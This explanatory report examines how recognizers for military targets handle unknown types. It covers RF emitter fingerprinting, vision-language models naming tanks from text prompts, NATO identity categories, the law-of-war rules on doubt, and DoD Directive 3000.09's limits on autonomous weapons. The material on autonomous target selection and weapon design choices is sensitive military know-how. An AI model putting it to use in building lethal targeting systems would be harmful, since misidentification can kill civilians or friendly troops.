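The researchers simulated four enrolled devices and one unknown device, and varied how much of the signal arrived directly and how much by reflection. With strong reflections that were absent from training, and a signal ten times as strong as the noise, the system detected 96.1% of the unknown device's signals. It also rejected 940 of the 8,000 signals from enrolled devices, or 11.8%, which is more than twice the 5% that the threshold was meant to allow. A change in conditions therefore causes false rejections here, as it does with radar images.

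The unknown device was also easy to distinguish from the enrolled devices. One of its simulated flaws, an imbalance between two parts of the transmitter, was 5%, compared with about 1% or less for the enrolled devices. An unwanted tone in its signal was more than twice as strong as in any of theirs. Although the network never trained on signals from unknown devices, the researchers chose one of its settings partly by how well it detected them.

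### Detectors that learn without labels

Verification requires labeled recordings of each enrolled device. Self-supervised methods are meant for situations where recordings are available but labels are not, as may happen in hostile territory. They train a network on a task whose correct answers come from the signals themselves, such as reconstructing a signal or recognizing two altered copies of the same one. The network's features can then be used to group signals by transmitter and flag those that fit no group.

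Krasnov, Milosheski and colleagues (2025), in *Design Principles of Zero-Shot Self-Supervised Unknown Emitter Detectors*, show that a detector's results depend heavily on what the devices transmit. If every device sends the same message, the signals differ only in noise and hardware flaws. If the messages differ, the network may group signals by content instead of by device.

One remedy is to plot each sample's two components as a point and give the network the resulting picture, which discards the order of the samples and, with it, much of the message. When the messages differed, this raised AUROC by up to 20 percentage points over the raw samples. Krasnov and colleagues cite an earlier detector that reached F1 scores of 80% to 87% without labels, but it was tested on WiSig, a public collection of Wi-Fi recordings in which all devices send the same message.

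A simple radar that repeats one pulse resembles the same-message case, so its fingerprint may be easier to isolate. A radar that keeps changing its waveform is closer to the harder case.

### Moving to a new receiver

A fingerprint system may have to work with a different receiver from the one that recorded its training signals, for example when an air force installs the system on another aircraft. *Cross-Receiver Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprinting via Structure-Anchored Joint Adaptation* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two opposite errors that can result.

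A new receiver has its own oscillator, sampling clock and filters, which slightly distort every signal. These distortions lower the familiarity scores of known devices, so the system rejects some of them. The usual remedy is to retrain the network so that the old and new receivers produce similar features. But retraining can also make the features of unknown devices more like those of known ones, which raises the unknown devices' scores and causes false acceptances.

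Yao and colleagues had no examples of the unknown devices, so they set the threshold using only signals from known devices at the old receiver. They also had 20 labeled signals per known device from the new receiver, but the network trained on these, which would make them a poor basis for a threshold. The threshold from the old receiver works only if known devices get similar scores at both receivers.

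Their training method encourages this in several ways. The network learns to classify signals from both receivers and to produce similar features for a device's signals at either receiver. A second network learns to identify the receiver from those features, while the first learns to produce features that make this harder. A further penalty keeps the probabilities steady when the signal changes slightly. In use, the system only compares the highest softmax probability with the threshold.

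The main test used Wi-Fi signals from 37 known devices and 77 unknown ones in the WiSig dataset. The table compares the method with earlier ones that the researchers adapted to the same task. The false acceptance rate is the share of unknown signals that the system accepts as known when it is set to accept 90% of known signals.

| Method | Known devices identified | False acceptance |
|---|---|---|
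| OpenMax | 76.6% | 75.8% |
| Autoencoder with distance score | 84.5% | 10.0% |
| Feature alignment | 88.7% | 29.8% |
| Adversarial alignment with Weibull fit | 90.1% | 29.7% |
| Yao and colleagues | 90.9% | 4.7% |

The two alignment methods identified known devices almost as well as the new method but accepted about six times as many unknown signals. This result fits the researchers' warning about retraining.

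Yao and colleagues also report an open-set classification rate of 0.958, measured as the area under the whole curve. This can't be right under their definition, because the area can't exceed the share of known signals labeled correctly, which was 0.909. The false acceptance rates don't depend on this calculation.

The 4.7% figure depends on a threshold that the researchers set using known test signals from the new receiver. With a threshold set at the old receiver to accept 80% of known signals, the system accepted only 0.75% of unknown signals at the new receiver, but it also rejected 25% of known signals there.

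The headline result came from the best of the ten pairs of receivers tested. False acceptance at 90% true acceptance averaged 12.8% across the ten pairs and reached 23.5% and 28.2% on the two hardest. It also ranged from 4.7% to 16.4% across six ways of splitting the devices into known and unknown. In a second test, with simulated signals of LoRa, a low-power radio standard for sensors, it averaged 12.9%.

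### Few tests on real radars

Yao and colleagues used no signals from military radars, which is typical of research on individual transmitters. White and colleagues write that public fingerprint data come largely from commercial communications devices, which are cheap and easy to obtain. More research exists on unknown radar types, including the studies by Charlish and Apfeld and by Scholl, but others have little public data to check it with. Agnihotri and Kaur explain that security classification and export rules keep recordings of real radars out of open research. *Towards Radar Emitter Recognition in Changing Environments with Domain Generalization* (2023) cites confidentiality as the reason for testing on an artificial set of ten emitters.

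Results from Wi-Fi devices may not carry over to radars. A radar's power and repeated pulses could make its fingerprint easier to measure, but tighter manufacturing could reduce the hardware flaws that produce the fingerprint.

Armed forces have recordings that researchers lack, but the labels on those recordings may be wrong. Zhang and colleagues list three causes in electronic warfare: distortion on the way to the receiver, errors in the software that processes intercepted signals, and jammers that send misleading signals. Wrong labels affect a system's ability to reject unknown transmitters as well as its ability to name known ones. If an analyst labels a new transmitter's signals as a known transmitter's, the system will learn to accept the new transmitter as the known one.

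## Vision-language models that name targets from text

The recognizers described so far need labeled examples of a target type before they can name it. A vision-language model, which learns from images and their captions, may need only the name. If an enemy brings T-62s to the front, an operator could add the type by writing "T-62 tank", provided the model has already learned to associate those words with the tank's appearance.

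### Matching images to words

The best-known model of this kind is CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021. Ramirez, Overman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition*, explain how it learns. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and another turns a text into an embedding of the same length. Each training step takes N images with their N captions and compares every image with every caption. The loss for image i is:

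loss = −log { exp(sᵢᵢ / t) / [exp(sᵢ₁ / t) + … + exp(sᵢ_N / t)] }

Here sᵢⱼ is the similarity between image i and caption j, and t, the temperature, controls how much small differences in similarity affect the loss. The loss falls when an image becomes more similar to its own caption and less similar to the other captions. CLIP adds the same loss with the roles of images and captions swapped.

An engineer writes a list of names, and the model picks the one whose embedding is most similar to the image's. Suppose a photograph of a T-62 has a similarity of 0.30 to "T-72 tank", 0.26 to "BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle" and 0.24 to "BTR-70 personnel carrier". These numbers are invented, but close values like them are typical. With a temperature of 0.01, softmax gives the T-72 a probability of 98%. If the engineer adds "T-62 tank" to the list, without changing the networks, and its similarity is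 0.32, the T-62 gets 88% and the T-72 drops to 12%.

This works only if the training captions distinguished between the two tanks. If most of them used only the label "Soviet tank", the similarities for "T-62 tank" and "T-72 tank" would be little help in telling the two apart. *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that the usual benchmarks for these models leave out such fine distinctions, so a good general score is weak evidence that a model can distinguish similar tanks.

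### Detectors that search for a name

Open-vocabulary detectors make the same comparison for regions of an image. *Vision-Language Model for Object Detection and Segmentation* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviews the main designs. YOLO-World adds CLIP's text network to a YOLO detector. An engineer can compute the embeddings of the target names in advance and build them into the detector, so a drone doesn't have to carry the text network. Grounding DINO combines text and image information at several stages, and uses the text to help choose candidate regions.

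Grounding DINO is slower than YOLO-World. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (Tsourveloudis, 2026) lists 3.2 images per second for a large Grounding DINO model and 52.1 for YOLO-World.

Grounding DINO and YOLO-World have had little chance to learn about military vehicles. According to *OVEarth-Bench* (2026), the small version of Grounding DINO trained on about 5 million images and YOLO-World on about 1.6 million. Both used Objects365, a collection of everyday photographs. The vehicle categories in Objects365 include fire trucks and hot-air balloons but no tanks (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, 2026).

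Liezenga and colleagues at the Dutch research organization TNO and several European defense companies and institutes then tested YOLO-World on 3,316 video frames of people and vehicles, including T-62s, T-72s and howitzers. The frames are not public, so no available model can have trained on them. Without further training, YOLO-World's average precision was 28% on ground footage and 16% on aerial footage. RT-DETR, a detector with a fixed list of classes, scored slightly higher, at 30% and 19%, so matching image regions to text gave no advantage in finding the vehicles.

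The figures somewhat understate both detectors' performance. In some cases the annotators' box included a tank's gun barrel and the detector's did not, which counts as a poor fit. But the test was easier than target recognition, because Liezenga and colleagues merged all vehicles into one class. They conclude that detectors still need training on military images.

### Why an open vocabulary is not an open set

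Before the engineer added "T-62 tank" to the list in the example, the model labeled the T-62 a T-72 with a score of 98%. As in a conventional recognizer, softmax divides 100% among the names supplied, so even a model trained on thousands of captioned T-62s will mislabel one if "T-62" is not on the list. *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2024) therefore redefines an unknown type for these models as one that is missing from the list of names, whether or not it was in the training data.

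Listing every vehicle in the world may not solve this problem. When Miller and colleagues added related categories to ImageNet's 1,000 names, the models became worse at both classifying known images and rejecting unknown ones.

Tsourveloudis saw a more extreme effect in aerial images containing 86,558 objects. Grounding DINO found only 218 of them when the prompt listed all 80 categories, and 2,650 when it listed only the categories present in each image (about three on average). Tsourveloudis calls confusion between names the main bottleneck. But the detector missed 97% of the objects even when the prompt listed only the right names, so the overhead view must have been a large part of the problem.

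Long lists of names reduce accuracy less on everyday photographs. In *VL-DINO*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested a new detector with 1,203 names at once. Its average precision on the rare categories was 40.6%, compared with 18.1% for a Grounding DINO with the same type of image network. Even a detector that handles long lists well can't use a name that isn't on the list, such as that of a launcher first seen in combat.

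### Rules for "none of these"

The simplest rule is a threshold. Miller and colleagues tested it with six image classifiers, including CLIP, on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. They ran each photograph once with all 1,000 names and once without the correct name, which made the pictured object an unknown. Many of the remaining names were closely related to the missing one, as "T-72" is to "T-62".

With the best score for each model, the AUROC was 80% to 85%. At a threshold that kept 95% of the correctly labeled images, the models also accepted 53% to 69% of the unknown ones, judging by the published counts. The raw similarity worked less well than the softmax percentage. For CLIP, its AUROC was 72%, compared with 80% for the softmax percentage. Vaze and colleagues had found that the raw score worked slightly better for ordinary networks.

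A softmax threshold also depends on the list. If it contains a single name, softmax gives that name 100% whatever the image shows.

The second rule adds negative labels, which stand for everything else. If one of them is the best match, the system answers "unknown". Miller and colleagues used random strings of letters, such as "braxl", and random points placed directly among the text embeddings as negative labels. The table shows the effect before any threshold is applied.

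| Model | Negative labels | Known images labeled correctly | Unknown images given a listed name |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | none | 62% | 100% |
| CLIP | 2,500 random strings | 57% | 70% |
| ImageBind | none | 77% | 100% |
| ImageBind | 2,500 random strings | 68% | 46% |
| SigLIP | none | 76% | 100% |
| SigLIP | 2,500 random points | 21% | 5% |

The negative labels also match images of known classes, and in some models they mostly match unknown images that a threshold would have rejected anyway. A meaningful negative label such as "other tank" might work no better for a T-62. The label's embedding would probably be close to those of all tanks, so it could match T-72s as well.

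Open-vocabulary detectors were harder to correct. Miller and colleagues tested seven, not including YOLO-World or Grounding DINO, and most of the seven already had a built-in entry for background. At a threshold that kept 95% of the correct detections, mislabeled unknown objects outnumbered correct detections by at least three to one. OV-DETR improved when given 100 random strings and lost only three points of mean average precision. Detic stopped mislabeling unknown objects when given 100 random points, but its correct detections fell from 14,670 to 371.

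The third rule suits larger models that answer in words. The prompt lists the known types and adds the option "novel".

### Detecting first and naming afterwards

Ranasinghe, VS and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models*, built a system that includes this option. The team comes from Johns Hopkins University and the US Army Research Laboratory. They had noticed that YOLO-World often draws a good box around an unfamiliar vehicle even when the name in the prompt is wrong, though with a confidence of only a few hundredths or thousandths. Their system works in two steps:

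1. YOLO-World searches the image for the single word "vehicle" and cuts out each object it finds.
2. A large vision-language model names the object in each cutout.

The researchers compared three kinds of prompt. The first asked the model to name the specific vehicle without giving any options. The second gave a list of vehicle types plus "novel". The third asked the model to describe the vehicle and reason step by step before answering, with or without a list. The table shows accuracy on DSIAC, a set of 2,595 images of eight military vehicle types at distances of 1 to 5 kilometers.

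| Model | 1 km, no list | 1 km, list | 1 km, list and reasoning | 2 km, list and reasoning | 3–5 km, list and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67% | 69% | 74% | 73% | 36% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67% | 68% | 74% | 70% | 33% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64% | 65% | 73% | 66% | 31% |
| CogVLM | 58% | 61% | 68% | 58% | 21% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 57% | 61% | 54% | 49% | 17% |
| CLIP | 14% | 17% | 18% | 14% | 1% |

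Range affected accuracy far more than the prompt did. Beyond 2 kilometers, accuracy roughly halved for the top three models, all commercial, and fell further for the others. Reasoning helped the commercial models but made several smaller models worse when they were also given a list.

The results without a list are probably too high. Models often used names that differed from those in the dataset, so Ranasinghe and colleagues counted the most frequent answer for each vehicle type as correct. A model that called every infantry fighting vehicle a "tank" could score 100% on that type.

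The experiment also provides little evidence about rejection, because the researchers don't report how often the models answered "novel" or how often that answer was right. A useful test would be to remove the T-72 from the list and count how many T-72s the model then labels "novel" instead of "T-62".

### Tests of newer models

The models in that table date from 2024 or earlier, and their successors are much better at identifying ordinary objects. On the November 2026 version of the *Visual Identification Benchmark*, from the computer vision company Roboflow, 13 of 73 models scored at least 95%. But the benchmark has only 32 images, and identifying ordinary objects is much easier than telling one tank from another at 3 kilometers.

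The 2026 tests closest to battlefield conditions used models small enough to run on a drone. For *Synthesizing the Kill Chain*, Barkley, George and Farimani (2026) recorded 55 short clips from the video game *Battlefield 6*. Grounding DINO searched each clip for a "military tank", and a vision-language model then examined the frame with the most confident detection. The table gives the accuracy of four models; B means billions of weights.

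| Model | Rejecting trucks and excavators | Intact or destroyed | Tank or infantry fighting vehicle | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 100% | 97.5% | 85% | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 100% | 95% | 90% | 10.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 80% | 47.5% | 55% | 2.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 93% | 70% | 70% | 4.8 |

Grounding DINO had marked all 15 trucks and excavators as military tanks, with confidence above the 0.6 threshold. Asking a second model whether the object is a tank worked well here as another way to get a "none of these" answer. But excavators are far unknowns. The harder choice between a tank and an infantry fighting vehicle was tested on only 20 clips, and the best score was 90%, or 18 correct answers, compared with about 10 from guessing. Game graphics may also be easier to interpret than a distant, blurred vehicle in a real image.

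Cutting the vehicle out of the image first, as Ranasinghe and colleagues did, still seems to help newer models. *Front-to-Back* (Mots'oehli and Babeli, 2026) tested seven models on matching a car seen by a front camera with the same car seen later by a rear camera. Most did better with a cutout than with the full scene. The best model reached 76.6% with cutouts, compared with 92.2% for people.

Liezenga and colleagues call ready-made vision-language models underexplored for military target recognition. The strongest current models may well beat the DSIAC results by a wide margin, but the game clips can't show how wide.

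### Radar images

According to Tsourveloudis, CLIP and similar models learned from hundreds of millions of captioned images. Hardly any of these would have been radar images, so the models match the text "T-62 tank" to the tank's appearance in photographs rather than to the bright points and shadow it produces in SAR. The amount of captioned radar data is now growing. *SARVLM* (2025), a paper presenting a vision-language model for SAR, cites two new collections, SARLANG-1M and SARChat-Bench-2M, whose names refer to one and two million items. For military vehicles, researchers have mostly had to write their own captions for MSTAR.

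Ramirez and colleagues retrained a small part of LLaVA-NeXT, a model with about 7 billion weights, to name ten vehicles and a set of test reflectors. They used 3,112 of the images for training. The best saved version named 98.2% of the test images correctly, but the researchers picked it by its test score, and the five versions they saved after the first pass through the data averaged 95.8%. In a second experiment, the model wrote full captions, such as "T-72, a tracked medium main battle tank", and was right 97.7% of the time.

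The fully trained version in the first experiment sometimes named vehicles that don't exist, such as the "D-72" and "D-214". The model writes a name in pieces, and it had apparently combined parts of "D7", a bulldozer, with parts of "T-72". Most of the other errors were confusions involving the BMP-2 and BTR-70. The images of these two vehicles were the only ones that the team had converted to JPEG with a particular tool, and they came from a different site than most of the rest. The researchers suspect that the model learned to recognize traces of the file compression instead of the vehicles.

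Retraining also made the model less flexible. When the team asked whether a vehicle was wheeled or tracked, the model usually just repeated a caption.

*SAR-RAG* (Ramirez, Overman and colleagues, 2026) adds a library of labeled radar images. For each new image, the system finds the five most similar library images and passes them to the model with their vehicle types and dimensions. An engineer could add a new vehicle type without retraining the model by adding radar images of it to the library, but a name alone would not be enough.

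The library raised accuracy only from 99.0% to 99.2%. The researchers had divided the images at random, so the library contained every type in the test and often the same vehicle from almost the same angle. They did not test a type that the model had never trained on. For such a type, the model would have to rely on the retrieved images, and the closest one showed the right type only 78% of the time. If the library had no images of T-62s, the search would still match a T-62 to five images of other vehicles, quite possibly T-72s.

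### New types, rare variants and wrong names

Adding a missing vehicle's name to the list does not help if the text network never learned that name, as may happen when the vehicle entered service after the model was trained. A description of the vehicle might help instead. Chang and Chen (2025), in *Zero-Shot Vehicle Model Recognition via Text-Based Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tried this with newly released cars. One model describes the car in words, the system looks up similar descriptions in a database, and a language model picks the make and model. Recognition improved by nearly 20% over CLIP, and adding a car took only a new description.

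An intelligence officer could describe a new launcher in the same way, from a parade photograph or a report. The method depends on differences that people can describe and the camera can resolve. "Tracked launcher with two large missile tubes" may be enough to find an unusual vehicle, but a T-72 variant that differs only in its sights and engine would have almost the same description as the standard tank. A launcher with no entry in the database would still have a closest match there, so this system would also need a "none of these" rule.

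Vision-language models can give convincing explanations for wrong labels. When Ranasinghe and colleagues added simulated rain to computer-generated desert scenes, GPT-4o labeled a tank as a boat, and its explanation cited the curved hull and the surrounding water. An operator who reads a plausible explanation may be less likely to check the image than one who sees only a label and a percentage. Models can also misclassify a vehicle's condition. In the video game test, Gemma 3 12B labeled 60% of the intact vehicles as destroyed.

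A nonsensical name is less dangerous than a real but wrong one, because software can check names against a list of real vehicles. That check would reject "D-72" but accept "T-72" as the label for a T-62. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) found in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* that some studies discard answers that are not on the supplied list instead of counting them as errors, which inflates accuracy. For a military user, such an answer might be the only sign that a vehicle is new.

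### Size and delay on board a weapon

Memory is a smaller obstacle than it was. Ramirez and colleagues shrank LLaVA-NeXT from about 30 gigabytes to 3.8 gigabytes by storing its weights less precisely. Barkley and colleagues ran all four of their models on a laptop graphics processor with 8 gigabytes of memory.

The delay is a more serious problem. Those models took 2.0 to 10.8 seconds to process a single image, and the fastest was also the least accurate. In the earlier missile example, running ten passes on each of 40 objects took 2 seconds in total. Larger models that run in a data center are no faster, and they need a radio link that an enemy can jam. Several of the best in Roboflow's test took about 5 to 10 seconds to answer.

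YOLO-World is fast enough for video, but it only compares image regions with names and can't reason about what it finds. Ranasinghe and colleagues suggest using large models on the ground to label images, then training small recognizers on those labels. A small recognizer would be fast, but it would again have a fixed list of types, and it would learn any labeling errors the large models made.

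## What "unknown" means to the machine and to the military operator

When a recognizer rejects an image, it reports "unknown," meaning that the object's type is not on its list. On a military display, the same word already means that nobody has established what the object is doing there or whose side it is on.

### The standard identities

Armed forces follow each detected object on their displays as a track, a series of related sightings, and give each track a standard identity. The table paraphrases the identity definitions in *MIL-STD-2525D*, the US Department of Defense's 2014 standard for map symbols. Those definitions come from a NATO agreement.

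| Identity | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Pending | The track has not yet gone through the identification process |
| Unknown | Someone has evaluated the track but not identified it |
| Assumed friend | Characteristics, behavior or origin suggest a friend |
| Friend | It belongs to a friendly nation, faction or group |
| Neutral | It neither supports nor opposes friendly forces |
| Suspect | Characteristics, behavior, origin or nationality make it potentially hostile |
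| Hostile | Characteristics, behavior or origin indicate a threat to friendly forces |

Newer editions of the symbol standards include the Department of Defense's *Joint Military Symbology* (2022) and a parallel NATO edition (2023).

Even "hostile" does not necessarily mean that anyone may open fire. The identities also depend heavily on behavior. For example, the 2014 standard uses "zombie" for a suspect aircraft that obeys air traffic control rules or follows a recognized traffic pattern.

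"Unknown" implies that an evaluation has taken place. If a recognizer has rejected a vehicle and no person has looked at it yet, "pending" is arguably the more accurate identity, because other units can then see that the vehicle still needs to be evaluated.

### Type and allegiance

The symbols themselves keep type and allegiance apart. The frame around a symbol shows the identity, and the icon inside shows the kind of object. A display can therefore show a tank in an "unknown" frame, or a "hostile" frame around an object that nobody can name. All four combinations occur in practice:

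| Situation | Recognizer's answer | Operator's identity |
|---|---|---|
| T-72 driving in a friendly column | T-72 | Friend |
| T-72 alone at a crossroads | T-72 | Unknown |
| Unfamiliar launcher firing at friendly troops | Unknown | Hostile |
| Unfamiliar truck parked near a village | Unknown | Unknown |

Russia and Ukraine both operate T-72s, so on that front a correct label gives almost no information about which side a tank belongs to. Software that automatically converted "T-72" to "hostile" would mark friendly tanks as hostile. Copying the recognizer's "unknown" into the identity field could instead downgrade a launcher that an operator had already marked as hostile.

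The list of known types can make this worse. If an engineer trains a recognizer only on enemy vehicles, every friendly vehicle is an unknown type. At best, the recognizer rejects a friendly vehicle as unknown, and at worst it labels the vehicle as an enemy with a high confidence score. Adding friendly vehicles to the training set is easier than most remedies, since an army can photograph and scan its own equipment from every angle. It doesn't help with captured vehicles, or when both sides use the same model.

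### Positive identification and legal doubt

US forces generally need positive identification before they attack. The rules-of-engagement card that American ground troops carried into Iraq in 2003 defined positive identification as reasonable certainty that a proposed target is a legitimate military target. Soldiers who lacked that certainty were to ask the next higher commander.

A soldier can meet this standard without knowing the target's type, for example by watching a strange vehicle fire rockets at a friendly position. Knowing the type isn't enough to meet it, because a T-72 may be friendly or its crew may be surrendering, so the recognizer's 99% is not the probability that an attack would be legitimate.

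The law of war has its own rules on doubt. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, contains three that bear on target recognition:

- Article 50 requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt.
- Article 52 covers objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. In case of doubt, the attacker must presume that they are not in military use.
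- Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that it is not.

The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. Since July 2023, though, the Pentagon has instructed commanders in its Law of War Manual to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. None of these rules gives a percentage. When Britain ratified the protocol, it declared that the presumption for people applies only if substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the available information.

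A recognizer may reject an object as unknown even when there is no legal doubt that it is military, such as a tracked vehicle with missile tubes that isn't on the recognizer's list. The opposite mismatch is more dangerous. If a recognizer labels a bus as a BTR-70 with 97% confidence, the law may require doubt, but the display gives the operator no reason for it. An "unknown" option is therefore not enough to make a weapon that attacks only objects with a known label comply with the legal rule on doubt.

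These articles also do not protect friendly troops from attack, since troops are combatants and not civilians. Their protection depends on positive identification and the rules of engagement.

### What can follow a rejection

The simplest response to an "unknown" result is to look again. Another image may allow the system to identify a half-hidden BMP-2, but not a T-62 that isn't on its target list. Watching the T-62 for ten minutes may still show the operator what it is doing and what it is traveling with.

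Another sensor can add a different kind of evidence. A thermal camera can show a running engine, and a receiver can detect a radar's signal. Friendly aircraft and some vehicles carry identification friend or foe (IFF), a system that answers a coded radio query. A valid reply is strong evidence that the target is friendly, but the lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that it's an enemy, since a friendly target's IFF may be broken and civilian vehicles don't carry it.

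A second source helps only if it can be right when the first is wrong. If two recognizers were trained on the same list of targets, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right, as with the members of an ensemble.

People can make the same mistake. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a US Army Ranger platoon in a long firefight in Afghanistan in August 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that enemy fighters were tracking the patrol and closing in. Snipers reported seeing enemy movement through their scopes, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorized them to fire, but they hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers.

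Ramos thinks software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. But he opposes letting machines make the decision in close ground combat because he believes they can't judge intent and context as a person can. His case supports the first point better than the second, since human judgment failed despite plenty of evidence.

The system can also pass the object to an operator. The image, the closest known types and a graded label such as "unknown tracked vehicle" give the operator a starting point for identifying it, which the label "unknown" alone does not.

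The last option is not to attack. This has little downside for a drone on a surveillance flight. A missile in flight cannot stop and wait, so its designers must decide in advance whether it will turn to a safe area, destroy itself or look for another target. For a crew defending a base against an incoming missile, holding fire may be the most dangerous choice.

### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, is the main US policy on weapons with autonomous functions. It requires them to complete engagements within a time frame, an area and other limits that match the intentions of the commander and operator. A weapon that can't do so must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing.

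A loitering drone that reaches the edge of its permitted area must therefore stop or ask its operator. The directive doesn't mention a recognizer that outputs "unknown". A designer could count "known types only" among the "other relevant environmental and operational constraints", so that an "unknown" output would trigger the same response, but the directive doesn't require this.

*DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023) compares the directive with the 2012 original, whose drafting Scharre led. The limit on area and the reference to other constraints are new, and Scharre takes them to mean that the Pentagon can't field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. He also points out that testing and training must now "provide sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as intended, which is a softer requirement than the original's "ensure."

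The directive's definition of failure also includes failures caused by decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations. The directive requires programs to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, but gives no figure for what is acceptable. It states that this requirement does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk by never engaging, which in effect rules out a threshold so strict that the weapon rejects almost everything.

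The most important definition for target recognition limits a semi-autonomous weapon to engaging individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator chose, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A drone sent to attack that formation can be semi-autonomous. A model of tank is not a specific target group, so a drone sent to attack any T-72 it finds is autonomous: its recognizer selects the targets.

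The directive normally requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. Before development, they must verify that the design, including its logic for selecting targets, accounts for risks to non-targets. This is the closest the directive comes to requiring that a recognizer reject unfamiliar objects. A recognizer that gives every tractor a military label would be hard to defend under this rule.

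Some systems don't need this review, including weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden attacks, if an operator supervises them and they target only equipment. The directive also doesn't apply to unarmed platforms, such as a surveillance drone whose recognizer mislabels a vehicle and passes the label to an artillery crew.

The rules may soon change. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline was September 3, but the January 2023 version still appears to be the latest public one.

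The memorandum was part of a push to adopt AI faster. US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary about the risk that a rapid revision would shorten testing or limit human judgment over the use of force. Shorter testing would be a particular problem here, because a recognizer that handles unknown targets badly can still do very well in a test that includes none.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the directive should be changed to treat the whole chain from detection to attack as a weapon system. Depending on the wording, that could bring the surveillance drone's recognizer under it.

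### Weapons that have lost their data link

Asking an operator requires a connection, which an enemy can jam. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) prohibited a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform, if it lost communications, from selecting and engaging any target that an authorized operator had not already selected.

The 2023 version omits that sentence. The practical effect may be small, because a semi-autonomous weapon still may engage only what an operator has selected, and a weapon designed to choose its own targets after losing its link has an autonomous mode, which normally requires senior review. But readers must now work out from the definitions a design rule that was previously stated clearly.

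Without a link, the system cannot obtain operator input, so of the two options only ending the engagement remains. Suppose a drone is searching for T-72s behind a jammed front and rejects one that has a new cage. If the designers programmed it to abort after a rejection, a crew can protect a tank by changing its appearance. If they programmed it to attack the closest match, the cage no longer protects the tank, but the drone may also attack a tractor with an unusual trailer. The designers must choose before launch, when they know least about what the drone will encounter.

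An operator can narrow the problem beforehand by limiting the search to a few minutes and a small area where reconnaissance has just found an enemy unit. Most objects in view are then likely to be targets. This approach relies more on the limits in the directive than on the recognizer.

### When a rejection is worth its cost

How strict should the recognizer be? C. K. Chow gave the classic answer in 1970. It compares the expected cost of a label with the cost of a rejection:

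expected cost of a label = C_error × (1 − p_max)

give the label if p_max ≥ 1 − C_reject / C_error

Here p_max is the probability of the most likely type, C_error is the cost of a wrong label, and C_reject is the cost of a rejection, such as an operator's time. A correct label has zero cost. If C_error is 20 times C_reject, the recognizer should reject any image with p_max below 95%. If C_error is 1,000 times C_reject, the threshold rises to 99.9%.

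When the probabilities are accurate, no other rule has a lower average loss. But softmax probabilities cover only the known types. At the 95% limit, the rule correctly rejects a half-hidden BMP-2 whose top probability is 55%. But it also accepts the T-62 from the first section, which the recognizer labeled a T-72 with 99% probability. The formula gives that label an expected loss of 0.2 checks, but the true loss is 20.

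The repair is easy to write down. If u is the probability that an object with this appearance belongs to an unknown type, the probability of the best label becomes:

(1 − u) × p_max

If u is 10%, the T-72's score falls from 99% to 89%, and the rule rejects the image, as it would for any u above about 4%. But u depends on how many T-62s are in the area and how closely they resemble T-72s. The training data contain neither, though an intelligence officer may be able to estimate the number of T-62s. If the recognizer can't distinguish the two tanks, the corrected rule rejects real T-72s along with the T-62s.

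Assigning the same penalty to every error is also too simple. Mistaking one enemy tank for another, such as a T-62 for a T-72, may spoil an intelligence estimate but make no difference to the decision to fire, whereas mistaking a bus for a T-72 could kill its passengers. Near unknowns are the hardest for a recognizer to reject, but mistakes about them are often not the most harmful. An engineer can set a separate penalty for each kind of error, and should set higher penalties for mistaking civilian or friendly vehicles for targets than for misidentifying another enemy tank.

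### Sixty-three flags

The operator's workload also depends on how many rejections there are to check. Suppose a drone finds 1,000 objects, of which 20 belong to unknown types. The recognizer wrongly rejects 5% of the 980 known objects, which is 49, and correctly rejects 70% of the unknown ones, which is 14. The operator has to check 63 rejections, of which 14 are correct. The recognizer gives the other six unknown objects a known label.

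Rejection makes the labels more reliable by reducing the number given to unknown objects from 20 of 1,000 to 6 of 937. But almost four out of five flags the operator sees are false alarms. The table shows variations of this example.

| Case | Flags | Correct flags | Unknowns that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 unknown objects, 5% false rejection | 63 | 14 (22%) | 6 |
| 20 unknown objects, 20% false rejection | 210 | 14 (7%) | 6 |
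| 200 unknown objects, 5% false rejection | 180 | 140 (78%) | 60 |

The second row shows what can happen when conditions change, as they did in the tests by Rainey and colleagues. At two minutes per flag, reviewing the flags takes about seven hours instead of two, although the recognizer finds no additional unknown objects. The third row uses the same recognizer as the first, and only the mix of objects differs. An operator who learned to distrust the flags in the first area would be wrong to distrust them in the third.

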